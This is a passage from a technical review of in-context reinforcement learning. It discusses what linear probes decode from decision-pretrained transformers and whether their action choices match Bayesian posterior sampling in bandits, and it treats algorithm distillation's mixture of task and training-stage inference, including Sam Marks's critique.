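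Kernel alignment A does not change when all the activation vectors are rotated together, because the similarities between them stay the same. A network could therefore build an excellent map in every task but orient it differently in each. A linear probe fitted on some tasks would then fail on others, because the direction that encoded "further left" in one task would encode something else in another.

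Fang and Rajan tested this by comparing states across environments. States in matching places had similar representations, even though their encodings were unrelated. The network had apparently learned a common coordinate system and used each context to place the new encodings in it. A linear probe needs such a coordinate system to work on tasks it was not trained on.

Goal states also had similar representations across environments, although the goals were in different places. A network could produce this pattern by adding a common "reward is here" component to whichever state is rewarded. Because that component would be the same in every task, it would identify the task only in combination with the state's position.

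### Position, direction and the path to the reward

Fang and Rajan fitted their decoders on 540 tasks and tested them on the other 60. Each task has its own encodings, so a decoder cannot succeed on the test tasks by memorising which vector goes with which place.

In the gridworld, the decoders recovered position with an error below 1 by the second layer. If the error is a distance in grid squares, always guessing the centre would give an average error of about 1.9. So by this layer the network has already computed much of the first part of the task, the assignment of encodings to places.

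Decoders could recover the second part, the location of the reward, as an angle to the goal, from both the query token and context tokens. At the query token, this angle is close to the action the network must output. In an open grid, any step that brings the agent closer to the goal horizontally or vertically is optimal, so an agent that knows the angle can act optimally without knowing the distance. For example, if the goal is 20° above the rightward direction, moving right is optimal whether the goal is near or far.

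It is more surprising that the angle to the goal can be decoded from the context tokens, because no action depends on the angle from a past state unless the agent returns there. The network seems to compute this angle in advance in case it receives a query about a similar state.

A good decoding score for the angle does not show whether the network computes the angle or only represents the horizontal and vertical displacement from the state to the goal. A linear decoder can approximate the angle from these displacements, though not exactly recover it. If the displacements were spread evenly over a disc, the horizontal displacement alone would account for 8/9 of the variance in the cosine of the angle. In both cases, the decoded quantity relates a state to the goal.

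A larger doubt is that the gridworld test tasks use the same 21 goal locations as the fitting tasks. On average, each goal appears in about 26 of the 540 fitting tasks. If the network held a goal label, with a separate direction for each location, alongside the state's position, a linear decoder could learn a contribution to the angle from each label and another from the position. Their sum would approximate the angle fairly well on the test tasks. This could be checked by holding out some goal locations when fitting the decoder. A decoder that relied on labels would have learned no contribution for those goals, while one that read a direction in a shared map should still work.

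In the tree mazes, the useful variable is whether a transition in the context lies on the path from the root to the reward, which decoders could predict from the activations. This variable helps in choosing actions because the shortest route to the reward starts with a step toward the root from any state off that path, and follows the path away from the root from any state on it. An agent that knows the path therefore needs to know only one other thing about the maze's branches, which is the way back toward the root.

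A seven-layer maze in which every junction splits in two has 127 states, but a path from the root to the deepest layer has only six transitions. Marking those six is a very compact way to store a policy for the entire maze.

Decoders did much worse on value, the discounted reward that an agent can expect from a state. Far from the reward, the r² was at most 0.53. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each option and choose the highest, so the poor decoding is evidence that these networks work in some other way. That evidence is hardly conclusive, because discounted values become small and similar far from the reward. With a discount factor of 0.8, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.17 at eight steps and 0.13 at nine, a difference that a linear decoder could easily miss. Poor decoding is also to be expected because the DPT objective trains the network to predict optimal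 actions, not how good those actions are.

Fang and Rajan discuss only the well-decoded variables in their main text. This is understandable in a paper about what a network computes, but it makes the main text a poor guide to how much of the task can be decoded linearly overall. They also analysed one selected model for each family of tasks, so their results don't show how much these representations vary between training runs.

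### From decoded variables to an algorithm

Fang and Rajan masked attention to learn which parts of the context affect the decision. Masking sets the attention weight from one token to another to zero, so the first no longer receives information from the second. If the network's actions get worse, the blocked connection mattered. They also used attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributes to the output.

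These tests help distinguish two ways of using a memory. When it is time to act, a conventional model-based planner would start at the query state, look up where each action leads, and continue until it reached the reward. In a transformer, the query token would have to gather the transitions along that route. With three layers, a query token that followed one transition per layer could cover only three steps, while opposite corners of the grid are eight steps apart and two of the deepest states in a seven-layer tree can be twelve apart.

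Alternatively, the model can do most of the computation at the context tokens. These can attend to earlier context tokens, combine the retrieved information, and store the result in their own residual streams, so the query token only has to collect the results. Fang and Rajan conclude that their networks work this way, with context tokens storing both raw experience and intermediate computations. They found that neither standard model-free learning, which relies on stored values, nor standard model-based planning described the networks well.

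Researchers infer that the network uses a different algorithm for each family of tasks. In the gridworld, it uses the context to place states on a common map, computes the direction from the query state to the goal, and chooses an action in that direction. In the tree mazes, it marks the context transitions between the root and the reward. It follows this marked path if the query state is on it and otherwise heads back toward the root.

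The network may not need a search to mark the path if it already represents where each state is in the tree. A transition away from the root lies on the path exactly when it leads to the rewarded state or to one of that state's ancestors. The network could therefore check each transition by comparing the position of the state it leads to with that of the rewarded state, without waiting for a neighbouring transition to be marked first.

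Both algorithms are consistent with the decoded variables, but some of their steps have stronger support than others. Masking a token removes everything the query could have read from it, including its position, reward and any marks. A drop in performance therefore shows that some of this information mattered, but not whether it was the angle or the path. A more specific test would change only the decoded angle, for example from right to up, and check whether the agent's next step changed to match.

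The contexts in these experiments are also fixed, offline datasets, not the network's own exploration. The experiments show what the network can extract from a given record. When a DPT explores for itself, its current guess about the task affects where it goes and therefore what it learns next, and its activations before it has found the reward may look quite different.

### One task, many different tokens

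Unusually, the information that identifies the task in these DPTs varies from token to token within a single task. In the gridworld, the angle to the goal depends on the state that each token describes. In the tree mazes, each transition's mark indicates only whether that transition is on the path. A probe trained to predict the same label from every token in a task could miss both kinds of information.

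The task can still be recovered from several tokens together. For example, if the columns and rows of the gridworld are numbered from 1 to 5, a context token for the state (1, 1) might indicate a goal diagonally up and to the right, which could be at (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) or (5, 5). A second token, for the state (5, 1), might indicate a goal straight up. Only (5, 5) fits both, so the two tokens together identify the task, although neither does alone.

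*From Memories to Maps* thus differs from *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, where the network uses a single vector to represent the posterior over several Markov chains. Training may explain much of this difference. A network trained repeatedly on the same chains can benefit from learning a code for each one. Fang and Rajan's networks receive new encodings in every task, so a code for one whole training task would be useless in the next.

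The goal location is a partial exception. The same 21 gridworld locations recur, so the network could have a code for each of them as well as the angles. The published decoders don't rule this out, but they do show that task information is present in a form tied to individual states and is available at many tokens.

The choice of probe target therefore matters as much as the choice of layer. Probing the same network for a goal label at the query token, a goal label averaged over the context, or a direction at each context token could give very different scores. A low score for the goal label at the query token would not mean that the network had failed to identify the task.

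### Later and larger DPTs

Researchers have since extended DPT to harder training data and much larger networks. They often describe the results in terms of task inference, but their experiments mostly measure how well the policy performs.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, wanted to train a DPT-like network without optimal labels. Their Decision Importance Transformer learns from the actions that mediocre policies took, but gives more weight to the better ones. Each action's weight in the loss is exp(A/η), where A is the action's advantage, meaning the return expected after taking it minus the return expected from the policy's usual behaviour. With η = 1, as in their experiments, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as an average action, and one with an advantage of −1 counts about 0.37 times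 as much.

They first derive this method for a policy π(a | s; w) that takes the task w as input. Because the task is unknown at deployment, they then replace w with the context and use a transformer. They state that the transformer "implicitly extracts task information" from the context, and refer to Lee and colleagues for a detailed discussion. Two additional transformers must also estimate values from past transitions without knowing which task produced them.

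The main experiments measure regret on linear bandits and returns in four environments: Dark Room, Miniworld and two continuous control problems. In Dark Room, the method was competitive with DPT on 20 unseen goals, even though DPT had access to optimal labels. This result would be hard to explain if the network ignored the task, so the assumption about the network's internals is reasonable, but these experiments do not examine those internals.

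Anyone probing these networks would need to account for how the data were collected. To include enough good actions in the Dark Room and Miniworld datasets, Dong and colleagues had the collecting policy take an optimal action with probability p at each step and a random action otherwise. Its movements therefore carry information about the goal before any reward, so a ceiling on decoding accuracy that assumes random exploration would be too low. The two value-estimating transformers would be an interesting comparison for Fang and Rajan's results. If a linear probe recovered value easily from a network trained to predict it but poorly from a DPT of the same size, the training objective would be the likely reason.

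In *VINTIX II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained the largest DPT discussed here, which is far larger than the networks whose internals Fang and Rajan could analyze. It has 928 million parameters, 16 layers and a context of 4,096 tokens, and it produces continuous actions by gradually transforming random noise. They trained it on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and the heating and cooling of buildings, and kept 46 further tasks for testing.

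Robots and buildings have different sensors and controls, so Polubarov and colleagues grouped tasks that have the same observations and actions and gave each group its own encoder and decoder. In this model, the choice of encoder therefore identifies the group, and only the differences within a group have to come from the observations and the context. A probe that distinguished driving from heating would show very little about what the network had inferred from either.

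Polubarov and colleagues ran one test aimed at the model's uncertainty. They fixed a query observation, gave the model contexts of 0, 10, 100 and 500 transitions from an expert demonstrator, and drew 100 actions for each context. As the context grew, the actions went from widely scattered to concentrated in narrow peaks, and the entropy of the action distribution fell steadily. Polubarov and colleagues consider this consistent with posterior sampling.

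The action distribution would narrow if the network were becoming more certain about its task. It would also narrow if the network matched the current observation to similar ones in the demonstrations and copied the expert's action, since a longer context contains closer matches. Copying would not require any belief about the task. Contexts of random actions, with rewards that still identified the task, would be a better test, because copying would then produce bad actions. Entropy also measures only how concentrated the actions are, so it would decline in the same way if the model had become confident in the wrong task.

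The model's returns are better evidence of task inference in some domains than in others. In four of the ten domains, including driving, the model came close to the demonstrator's performance on training tasks in its first episode, starting from an empty context. It may have recognised those tasks quickly from what it observed, or one policy may work well for all of them. On unseen tasks, more demonstrations helped in Meta-World, a collection of robot manipulation tasks, and in two other domains, but made little difference in the remaining seven. Meta-World would therefore be a promising place to look for task information that comes from the context.

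The obvious place for such a probe is the single 1,536-dimensional vector that the transformer passes at each step to the part of the network that produces the action. That part's only other inputs are random noise and a time signal for transforming the noise into an action, so anything inferred from the context can affect the action only through the vector. The main experiments in *VINTIX II* do not probe it, so the evidence that the model can extract task information is behavioural, and the internal evidence for DPTs still comes from three-layer networks in grids and mazes.

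## Do decision-pretrained transformers track a Bayesian posterior over tasks?

An ideal DPT averages the optimal policies for the tasks that remain possible, weighting them by the task belief, so it acts as if it held that belief. Theorists have worked out when training should produce such a network. Tests of the networks' action probabilities provide the most direct evidence on whether it does in practice.

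### From optimal labels to posterior sampling

Posterior sampling draws one task from the belief, acts optimally for that task, then updates the belief and draws again. Researchers call the bandit version Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who introduced it in 1933.

Lee and colleagues prove that an ideal DPT behaves the same way as posterior sampling. For a single decision, posterior sampling draws task w with probability b(w) and then takes action a with probability π*_w(a | s). Its probability of taking a is therefore the same weighted average that the ideal DPT outputs, so the network can sample an action from that average without first drawing a task.

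The two methods can differ over a longer episode. Posterior sampling keeps the same task until the episode ends, while a DPT samples a new action at every step. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be at either end of a corridor, each end is five squares away, and the context grows only between episodes. Posterior sampling picks an end and reaches it in five steps. The DPT steps left or right with equal probability at every square, and this random walk takes 25 steps on average to reach an end.

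Lee and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for a modified DPT. Besides the context and the query state, the modified network receives a list of other states, each with an optimal action for the same task. During an episode, the list contains the states the agent has visited and the actions the network chose there. The network treats these actions as if someone who knew the task had chosen them, so after h steps its weight on task w is proportional to

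b(w) · Πᵢ π*_w(aᵢ | sᵢ),

with i running from 1 to h. In the corridor, one step to the left removes all the weight from the right-hand goal, and the agent keeps going left.

An observer of a posterior sampler would use the same formula to guess which task it had drawn. The proof is then by induction. The first action has the same distribution under both methods, and if the first h steps have the same distribution, so does the next one. A bandit episode lasts one step, so the list is empty and the theorem covers the ordinary DPT. Lee and colleagues describe the ordinary DPT as a convenient approximation in tasks like Dark Room.

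The theorem assumes that the trained network matches the training distribution exactly, for every query and context. It also assumes that the policies that collected the contexts had no access to the task, a condition that Lee and colleagues call compliance. All compliant policies that can produce the same contexts lead to the same ideal network. Expert demonstrations are not compliant, and training on contexts that favoured the best arm changed the DPT's behaviour in their bandit experiments. It acted like a cautious algorithm that prefers arms with a good worst-case estimate, while the standard DPT resembled Thompson sampling.

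Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, replace the exact match with a bound on the error. They show that a transformer trained on an expert's actions imitates the expert's average behaviour given the history. For DPT the expert knows the task, and its average behaviour is Thompson sampling. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total expected reward over T steps differs from that of Thompson sampling by at most

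c T² √R · (√(log(𝒩T/δ)/n) + √ε).

Here c is a constant, n is the number of training trajectories, 𝒩 measures the size of the class of networks, and ε measures how far the best network in that class is from Thompson sampling. R measures the mismatch between the contexts that Thompson sampling would generate and the contexts in the training data, and equals 1 when the two have the same distribution.

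R can be very large. For a policy that always pulls the same arm, compared with training data collected by choosing between two arms at random, R is 2ᵀ, which passes a million after 20 pulls. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* that this exponential growth makes the bound uninformative in practice. A DPT that explores for itself also creates contexts unlike its training data. To address this, they let the partly trained network collect some of the training contexts, and in their experiments it supplied two thirds of the data in the later phase of training.

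The other error term, ε, can be small in principle. Lin and colleagues construct a transformer that approximates Thompson sampling in linear bandits, where an arm's expected reward is the inner product of its known feature vector and a hidden parameter vector. The transformer's roughly √T layers fit a regression to past rewards and compute matrix square roots. The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

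The result also depends on DPT's log-probability loss. Wang and colleagues show that training with squared error gives the posterior mean of the optimal action instead, and absolute error gives its median. Suppose the best price for a product is equally likely to be 2 or 4. A network trained with the log-probability loss would try each price half the time, while one trained with squared error would always charge 3. If customers respond to a price of 3 in the same way in both cases, the second network never gets evidence about which price is best. The transformers in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* estimate the value of each action and choose the one with the highest estimate, so how often they choose an action doesn't reflect the posterior probability that it is optimal either.

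### A two-armed bandit

We can check the belief by hand in a small example. Arms A and B give a reward of 1 with unknown probabilities p_A and p_B, and otherwise give 0. Before the first pull, each probability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A task is a pair of values (p_A, p_B).

The agent pulls A once and wins. This makes high values of p_A more likely, and its probability density becomes 2p. Nothing has changed for B. If p_A has some value p, the chance that p_B is lower is also p, so the probability that A is the better arm is

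∫₀¹ p · 2p dp = 2/3.

Thompson sampling therefore picks A with probability 2/3, and so does an ideal DPT.

Now suppose the agent pulls A again. Under its belief, it wins with probability 2/3. A win raises the probability that A is better to 3/4, and a loss lowers it to 1/2. The average is

2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3,

the same as before the pull. If the agent pulls B instead, it expects to win half the time. The probability that A is better becomes 1/2 after a win and 5/6 after a loss, and the average is again 2/3.

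A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. A posterior sampler's probabilities are martingales because an agent that expected, on average, to become more confident in A should already be more confident in A. The average has to use the agent's own predictions of what will happen. If the agent instead imagined winning on A with probability 0.9, its average would rise to 0.725.

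In the example, a win on A followed by a loss gives the same belief as a loss followed by a win, so the order of the context should not matter. The number of pulls and the total reward for each arm therefore form a sufficient statistic for the task. They also suffice when rewards have Gaussian noise of known variance, so rewards of 0.2 and 0.8 from an arm should have the same effect as two rewards of 0.5. A posterior sampler must give the same action probabilities for any two contexts with the same pull counts and total rewards for each arm, a property called sufficient-statistic invariance.

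Falck, Wang and Holmes used the martingale property to test language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). If a model's predictions give every ordering of the data the same probability, they must be martingales, and under mild conditions de Finetti's theorem guarantees that they are equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden parameter. Falck and colleagues had models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 generate further data points and compared their predictions before and after. The predictions were stable over short continuations but drifted over longer ones. DPTs might be expected to do better because they train on bandits, where order doesn't matter, while language models learn mostly from text, where it does.

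A network can have both properties without inferring anything. For example, a policy that ignores its context and picks each arm with probability 1/2 has both.

### Tests of trained networks

In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Weiqin Chen, Xinlong Du and colleagues at Purdue University turned the two properties into statistical tests. Their definition of a posterior sampler allows any prior over tasks and any fixed rule for choosing an action once the task is known, so a network does not fail the tests merely because it learned a slightly wrong prior.

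Chen and colleagues trained networks with four layers and a width of 32 on five-armed Gaussian bandits, five-armed Bernoulli bandits like the one above, and ten-armed linear bandits. DPT predicts only actions, so it cannot generate the imagined rewards that the martingale test needs. They therefore added two variants. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, which makes it similar to algorithm distillation.

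Each invariance test used 5,000 new environments, with one context from each. Some contexts came from fixed datasets and others from the network's own exploration. The test altered each context without changing its sufficient statistic and compared the network's action probabilities before and after. One alteration sorted the steps from lowest to highest reward. The other replaced each arm's rewards with their average plus random noise, adjusted to keep that arm's total the same. Bernoulli contexts were only sorted, because replacement would have produced rewards other than 0 and 1. A Hotelling test, which extends the paired t-test to several variables, then checked whether the average change was zero for every arm.

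The martingale test used one fixed starting context for each type of bandit and each way of collecting contexts. The network generated 5,000 continuations of each context from its own predictions, and the same statistical test checked whether its average action probabilities had changed. This was repeated with starting contexts of 25 to 400 steps and continuations of 50 to 450 steps.

| Network | What it predicts | Invariance tests failed | Martingale tests failed |
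|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | Optimal action | 56 of 56 | Not testable |
| DPT′ | Optimal action and its reward | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | Next action and reward of Thompson sampling | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Both of GDPT's exceptions were in Bernoulli bandits, with starting contexts that the network itself had collected. Their p-values were 0.099 and 0.094, above the 0.05 threshold.

These failures occurred even where the networks made good decisions. In Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret, the reward it lost by not always pulling the best arm, closely followed that of Thompson sampling. Given fixed datasets, DPT′ also chose almost as well as Thompson sampling. Performing about as well as Thompson sampling is therefore weak evidence of posterior sampling, but in Lee and colleagues' bandit experiments with DPT, it was the main evidence for the theorem.

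Sensitivity to order does not explain all of these failures. Chen and colleagues had given their networks positional encodings, which Lee and colleagues had left out. To test whether order mattered, Chen and colleagues built versions of DPT and DPT′ that could not respond to it. They removed the positional encodings, let every token attend to every other token, and averaged over the context tokens at the output. Sorting the context then had no effect on the action probabilities in Gaussian bandits, but the networks still failed every replacement test, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

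### How much the failures reveal

Many of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but a p-value depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the violation. Dividing the Hotelling statistic by the number of samples and taking the square root measures the size as the average change in standard deviations, along the combination of arms that makes it largest. With five arms and 5,000 contexts, any value above about 0.04 is significant. When Chen and colleagues sorted fixed Gaussian contexts of 50 steps, DPT's p-value was 2.88 × 10⁻¹¹², which corresponds to a change of about 0.32 standard deviations. Five-armed results with p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ correspond to changes of more than 0.5. DPT's weakest failure, in a linear bandit with replaced rewards, corresponds to about 0.08.

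Some of these effects are not trivial, but standard deviations do not translate directly into probabilities. An average shift of 0.32 standard deviations is about three percentage points if sorting typically changes an arm's probability by ten points in either direction, but only about a third of a point if it typically changes it by one.

The test can also miss large violations because it averages over environments. Suppose a network treats all five Gaussian arms alike but gives too much weight to recent rewards. Sorting could change its choice in almost every context, but the network would still pass because no arm would be chosen more or less often on average. For Gaussian and Bernoulli bandits, a failure therefore shows that the alteration shifts the network toward particular arms. An exact posterior sampler would never do this, but the average change is a poor measure of how far a typical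 decision is from the posterior. Taking the absolute change in each context before averaging would be more informative.

The altered contexts are also unusual. A random policy almost never produces hundreds of rewards in increasing order, and the replacement noise has a variance of about 0.33, while the Gaussian rewards in training had a variance of 0.09. An exact posterior sampler would ignore both differences, but training does little to teach a network to ignore patterns that never appear in its data. The network could approximate the posterior well on ordinary contexts and still fail these tests.

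A Bayesian agent with different assumptions could also fail. If it thought the arms' payoffs might drift over time, it would give more weight to recent rewards. If it did not know how noisy the rewards were, their spread would affect its belief. Chen and colleagues recognise this limit for DPT but argue that the Gaussian reward predictions of DPT′ and GDPT remove it. However, the shape of a network's reward predictions does not determine how it learns from past rewards, so the limit seems to apply to all three networks.

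The martingale results for DPT′ have a more basic problem. DPT′ learns to predict the reward of the best arm rather than the arm it pulls. In the two-armed example, after the first win on A, the better of the two arms has an average win probability of 3/4. A perfectly trained DPT′ would therefore generate imagined wins with probability 3/4 on either arm, but the correct probabilities are 2/3 for A and 1/2 for B. After one imagined pull, its average probability of picking A would fall from 48/72 to 47/72. This error is small, but such errors can accumulate over hundreds of imagined pulls. DPT′ would fail the martingale test even if its action probabilities were exactly right, so its 80 failures are not good evidence against posterior sampling.

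GDPT learns from the rewards of arms that Thompson sampling pulled, so its failures are more informative, provided its reward predictions depend on the arm it has just chosen. The Gaussian results still need care because Lee and colleagues' version of Thompson sampling assumes a Gaussian prior over the arms' average payoffs, while in these bandits the averages are uniform between 0 and 1. If Chen and colleagues used the same version, even a perfect GDPT would predict actions using the Gaussian prior and rewards using the uniform one.

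The Bernoulli bandits are a cleaner test because the usual form of Thompson sampling for them assumes the same uniform prior that generates the environments. GDPT came closest to passing there. Its p-values ranged from 0.013 to 0.099 with self-collected starting contexts of 50 steps, but every Bernoulli p-value was below 10⁻²³ with starting contexts of 200 steps or more. Each group of tests uses only one starting context, so these results show that violations occur, but not how common they are.

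The invariance tests are good evidence that these small networks are not exact posterior samplers for the bandits they trained on. The tests do not establish whether the networks approximate the posterior, and they cannot show where the errors arise. A network could compute an accurate posterior in its middle layers and distort it in later layers.

### Probing for the posterior itself

Action probabilities show only part of a belief. The probability that A is the better arm is 1/2 before any pulls and also after one win and one loss on A, although the agent knows more about A in the second case. A further win on A would raise it to 2/3 in the first case but only to 3/5 in the second. A transformer can reread its whole context at every step, so it could output 1/2 in both cases without representing the difference. If a probe could distinguish the two cases from the activations that produce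 the action, those activations would contain more of the posterior than the action requires.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) used a posterior probe on transformers that were not DPTs. The networks had to identify which of four hidden answers was correct, and could pay to use tools that returned noisy evidence. The prompt gave the prior probabilities and each tool's reliability, so the exact posterior was easy to compute for any history.

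The probe was a ridge regression that predicted the log posterior odds between answers from the residual stream of the last layers. Log odds suit a linear probe because each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to them. If a tool result is three times as likely under answer 1 as under answer 2, it adds log 3 to the log odds of 1 against 2, whatever the earlier evidence was. Wu and colleagues fitted the probe on 20,000 histories and tested it on histories from 20,000 other tasks.

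They then checked whether the decoded beliefs changed correctly. They decoded a belief before a new tool result, applied the exact Bayesian update to it, and compared the updated belief with the one they decoded after the result. This test is stricter than decoding at a single moment because a probe's errors before and after an update may be inconsistent with each other. They also reordered the evidence while keeping the posterior fixed.

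Wu and colleagues trained some networks with a reward for the final answer and others with a reward for immediate progress. On 1,024 histories where an optimal policy and a short-sighted one disagreed, the first group chose the optimal action 88.7% of the time and the second 11.4%. Yet when measured with the probe, the errors in decoding and updating the posterior were similar for both groups. The difference in behaviour therefore seems to come mainly from the decision rule, which a test of actions alone could not have shown.

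The same approach would work on a DPT in a Bernoulli bandit, with each arm's pull count and total reward as additional targets. An untrained network would again be an essential baseline. The experimenter could then sort the contexts as Chen and colleagues did. If the action probabilities changed but the decoded posterior did not, the error would probably arise between the belief and the output. If both changed, the network's estimate of the task would itself depend on the order of the evidence.

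## What can be decoded from transformers trained by algorithm distillation?

A transformer trained by algorithm distillation (AD) learns from the actions of an agent that is still learning, so its predictions depend on both the task and how much that agent has learned. A DPT mainly has to infer the task, because it learns from optimal actions. Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no published probe of task identity in an AD model. The training objective, the models' behaviour and experiments on similar networks are the best guides to what such a probe would find.

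### Learning from learning histories

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues trained the first AD models on the saved learning histories of a source algorithm. If oₜ is the observation at step t of history n, and hₜ₋₁ is everything before it, the transformer P learns by minimising

−Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ).

Algorithm distillation trains the network by ordinary imitation. The rewards are only inputs, and no term in the loss favors better actions than the ones in the data. The network can still learn to improve because the actions in the data get better over each history.

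Whole histories are too long for a transformer to process efficiently, so each training example is a window of consecutive steps from one history. At test time, the context contains the transformer's own most recent steps.

The context window has to span several episodes. A source agent's policy changes little within one episode, so a shorter window shows what is practically a fixed policy, and the transformer can predict well by copying it. A short window can also leave out the goal's location, because each new Dark Room episode starts with the agent back at the centre and nothing in it indicates where the last reward was. Laskin and colleagues trained networks with different window lengths and saw the first signs of in-context learning at about one episode. Near-optimal learning needed windows of two to four episodes.

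Their networks had four layers and a width of 64. For the grid worlds, the data came from A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of an agent act in parallel and train one shared network. AD improved in context in Dark Room, in a harder 17 × 17 version that gives only one reward per episode, in Dark Key-to-Door and in the image-based Watermaze. It eventually matched RL², an earlier method that trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning over several episodes, in the grid worlds and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. A transformer trained on equally long windows of only expert data mostly failed to learn in context, so a long context was not enough without examples of learning.

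AD also needed fewer episodes to learn than its source algorithm. Laskin and colleagues attribute this to the source algorithm's 100 parallel copies. They saved each copy's history separately, so each history shows a policy improving from the experience of all 100. They got a similar speed-up by training AD on every tenth episode of a single-copy agent's history.

### Two hidden variables

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* describes AD as Bayesian imitation, in which the network infers a hidden parameter and then acts as the source agent would at the corresponding stage of its training. That parameter has to cover both the task w and the stage k. For a window C and current state s, the ideal prediction is

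P(a | s, C) = Σ_w Σ_k b(w, k) π_{w,k}(a | s, C).

Here b(w, k) is the probability, given the window and the current state, that the source agent was at stage k on task w, and π_{w,k} is the average behaviour of the agents at stage k on task w that could have produced the window.

In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) derive a mixture over tasks alone, using the full history as context. They conclude that AD first infers the task and then acts as the source algorithm would on it. But they also define a reinforcement learning algorithm as a rule that turns a history into action probabilities. Under that definition, the same history gives the same action probabilities on every task, so all the terms in their mixture are equal and the result doesn't depend on which task is inferred.

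For example, UCB, the source algorithm in both papers' bandit experiments, picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus for rarely pulled arms. A network with every pull in its context can compute this sum without representing any belief about the task.

Knowing the task helps predict the source agent's actions when the agent has learned something that the context does not show. A window from the middle of a history leaves out the agent's earlier experience. If several copies of the agent train in parallel, the context also leaves out what the other copies experienced, so one copy may head straight for a goal that only the others have reached. Both conditions apply to Laskin and colleagues' grid-world data, so an ideal network trained on that data would have to infer the task.

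Suppose the goal is at the left or right end of a corridor. An untrained source agent steps either way with probability 1/2, and a trained one steps toward its goal with probability 0.9. All four combinations of task and training stage are equally likely at first. The context window contains two left steps and no reward.

| Goal | Source agent | Probability of two left steps | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
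| Left | Untrained | 0.25 | 19% |
| Right | Untrained | 0.25 | 19% |
| Left | Trained | 0.81 | 61% |
| Right | Trained | 0.01 | 1% |

The goal is now on the left with probability 80%, although the window contains no reward. The ideal network predicts another left step with probability 74%. It would make the same prediction if the goal were certainly on the left and the agent had a 60% chance of being trained. The action probabilities therefore can't distinguish uncertainty about the task from uncertainty about the stage.

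The order of the context also matters when a model infers the stage. Sorting a window from low to high reward makes it look like the record of a fast learner, so an ideal AD network should change its prediction. The sorting test that revealed violations in DPTs would not be a fair test of an AD model trained on windows like these.

### Separating the task from the stage

A probe can appear to decode the task when it is decoding the source agent's competence. In a 20-step Dark Room episode where every step on the goal earns a reward of 1, a perfect agent earns 20 if the goal is next to the centre and 13 if it is in a corner. Activations that tracked only the total reward would therefore predict the goal's distance from the centre but not its direction. Nearby goals are also easier to find by chance, so source agents probably master them sooner. At any fixed point in training, the more competent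 agents would tend to be the ones with nearby goals.

Pooling windows from all stages causes a different problem, because later windows contain more rewards and more purposeful movement, which make the goal easier to identify. A probe's score would therefore rise with the stage even if the network always extracted the same share of the available information.

To separate the goal from the stage of learning, an experimenter could collect windows of equal length for every goal at, say, five levels of competence. The share of the best possible return measures competence better than the number of training updates does, because some goals take longer to learn. The experimenter would then fit a goal probe on four of the levels and test it on the fifth, with goals that are also absent from the fitting data. If the probe succeeds, the network encodes the goal in much the same way whether the context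 comes from a novice or an expert. To test a stage probe, the experimenter would fit it on some goals and test it on others at the same levels of competence.

Each level also needs its own decoding ceiling, because the movements of a more competent agent reveal more about the goal.

A stricter test would compare two context windows that contain the same rewarded step but differ in the rest of the movement, which is aimless in one and direct in the other. The reward makes the goal certain in both, so any difference in the decoded goal would come from the apparent stage of learning.

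A low goal score at early stages would not necessarily mean that the network failed to detect the evidence. If all untrained source agents move at random, their next actions don't depend on the goal, so the network can predict them without representing it.

The network might also map the window directly to a policy, such as "usually move up and left", that reflects both the task and the stage without representing them separately. A goal probe might then work within each level of competence but fail on a new one.

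### A learning procedure or a shortcut?

Laskin and colleagues argue that AD distils the source algorithm's process of improvement itself.

Sam Marks disputes this in a LessWrong post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*. He points out that Dark Room's 81 tasks differ only in the location of the goal, which a single success reveals. An agent could do well by returning to where an earlier episode ended in a reward and otherwise wandering more or less at random. Marks suspects that AD learned roughly this rule, along with a tendency to act less competently when the context seems to come from a novice.

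Marks also proposes an explanation for why the network trained on expert data fails. Every expert episode succeeds, so the network can't learn from the rewards how to respond to failure. It probably goes to a familiar goal and keeps returning there. Laskin and colleagues say that this network could not explore at test time because its training data contained no exploration. The two explanations are compatible, and Marks accepts that the network fails to explore.

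In a reply to the post, one commenter was unsurprised by the paper, since generative models can simulate many kinds of agents, including ones that learn. Another asked whether Watermaze was harder because it has images and a larger space. Marks estimated that the context window in Watermaze covered only one or two episodes, but said that the agent could still return to where the previous episode had ended.

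The same commenter asked why a network trained on whole learning histories imitates the slow early part so poorly. The task-and-stage mixture may explain this. Suppose untrained source agents succeed in 10% of episodes, trained ones succeed in 90%, and both are equally common in the data. A window with two successes then comes from a trained agent with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. At test time the network generates its own context, so after two lucky successes the best prediction is a trained agent's next action. The source algorithm might have needed hundreds more episodes to reach that level. If this partly explains AD's speed, a stage probe's estimate should jump after a lucky success.

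Laskin and colleagues' other experiments rule out some simple shortcuts, but not Marks's rule. In Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not learn in context on the test tasks, and the best networks had trained on 1,212 or 2,424 of the 6,561 possible tasks. Most pairs of key and door squares were therefore new to the best networks, and replaying policies for memorised pairs would often have led to the wrong square. But with 1,212 random pairs, each square holds the key in about 15 of them. A network could learn to return to one rewarded square and then the other. This is only a small extension of Marks's rule.

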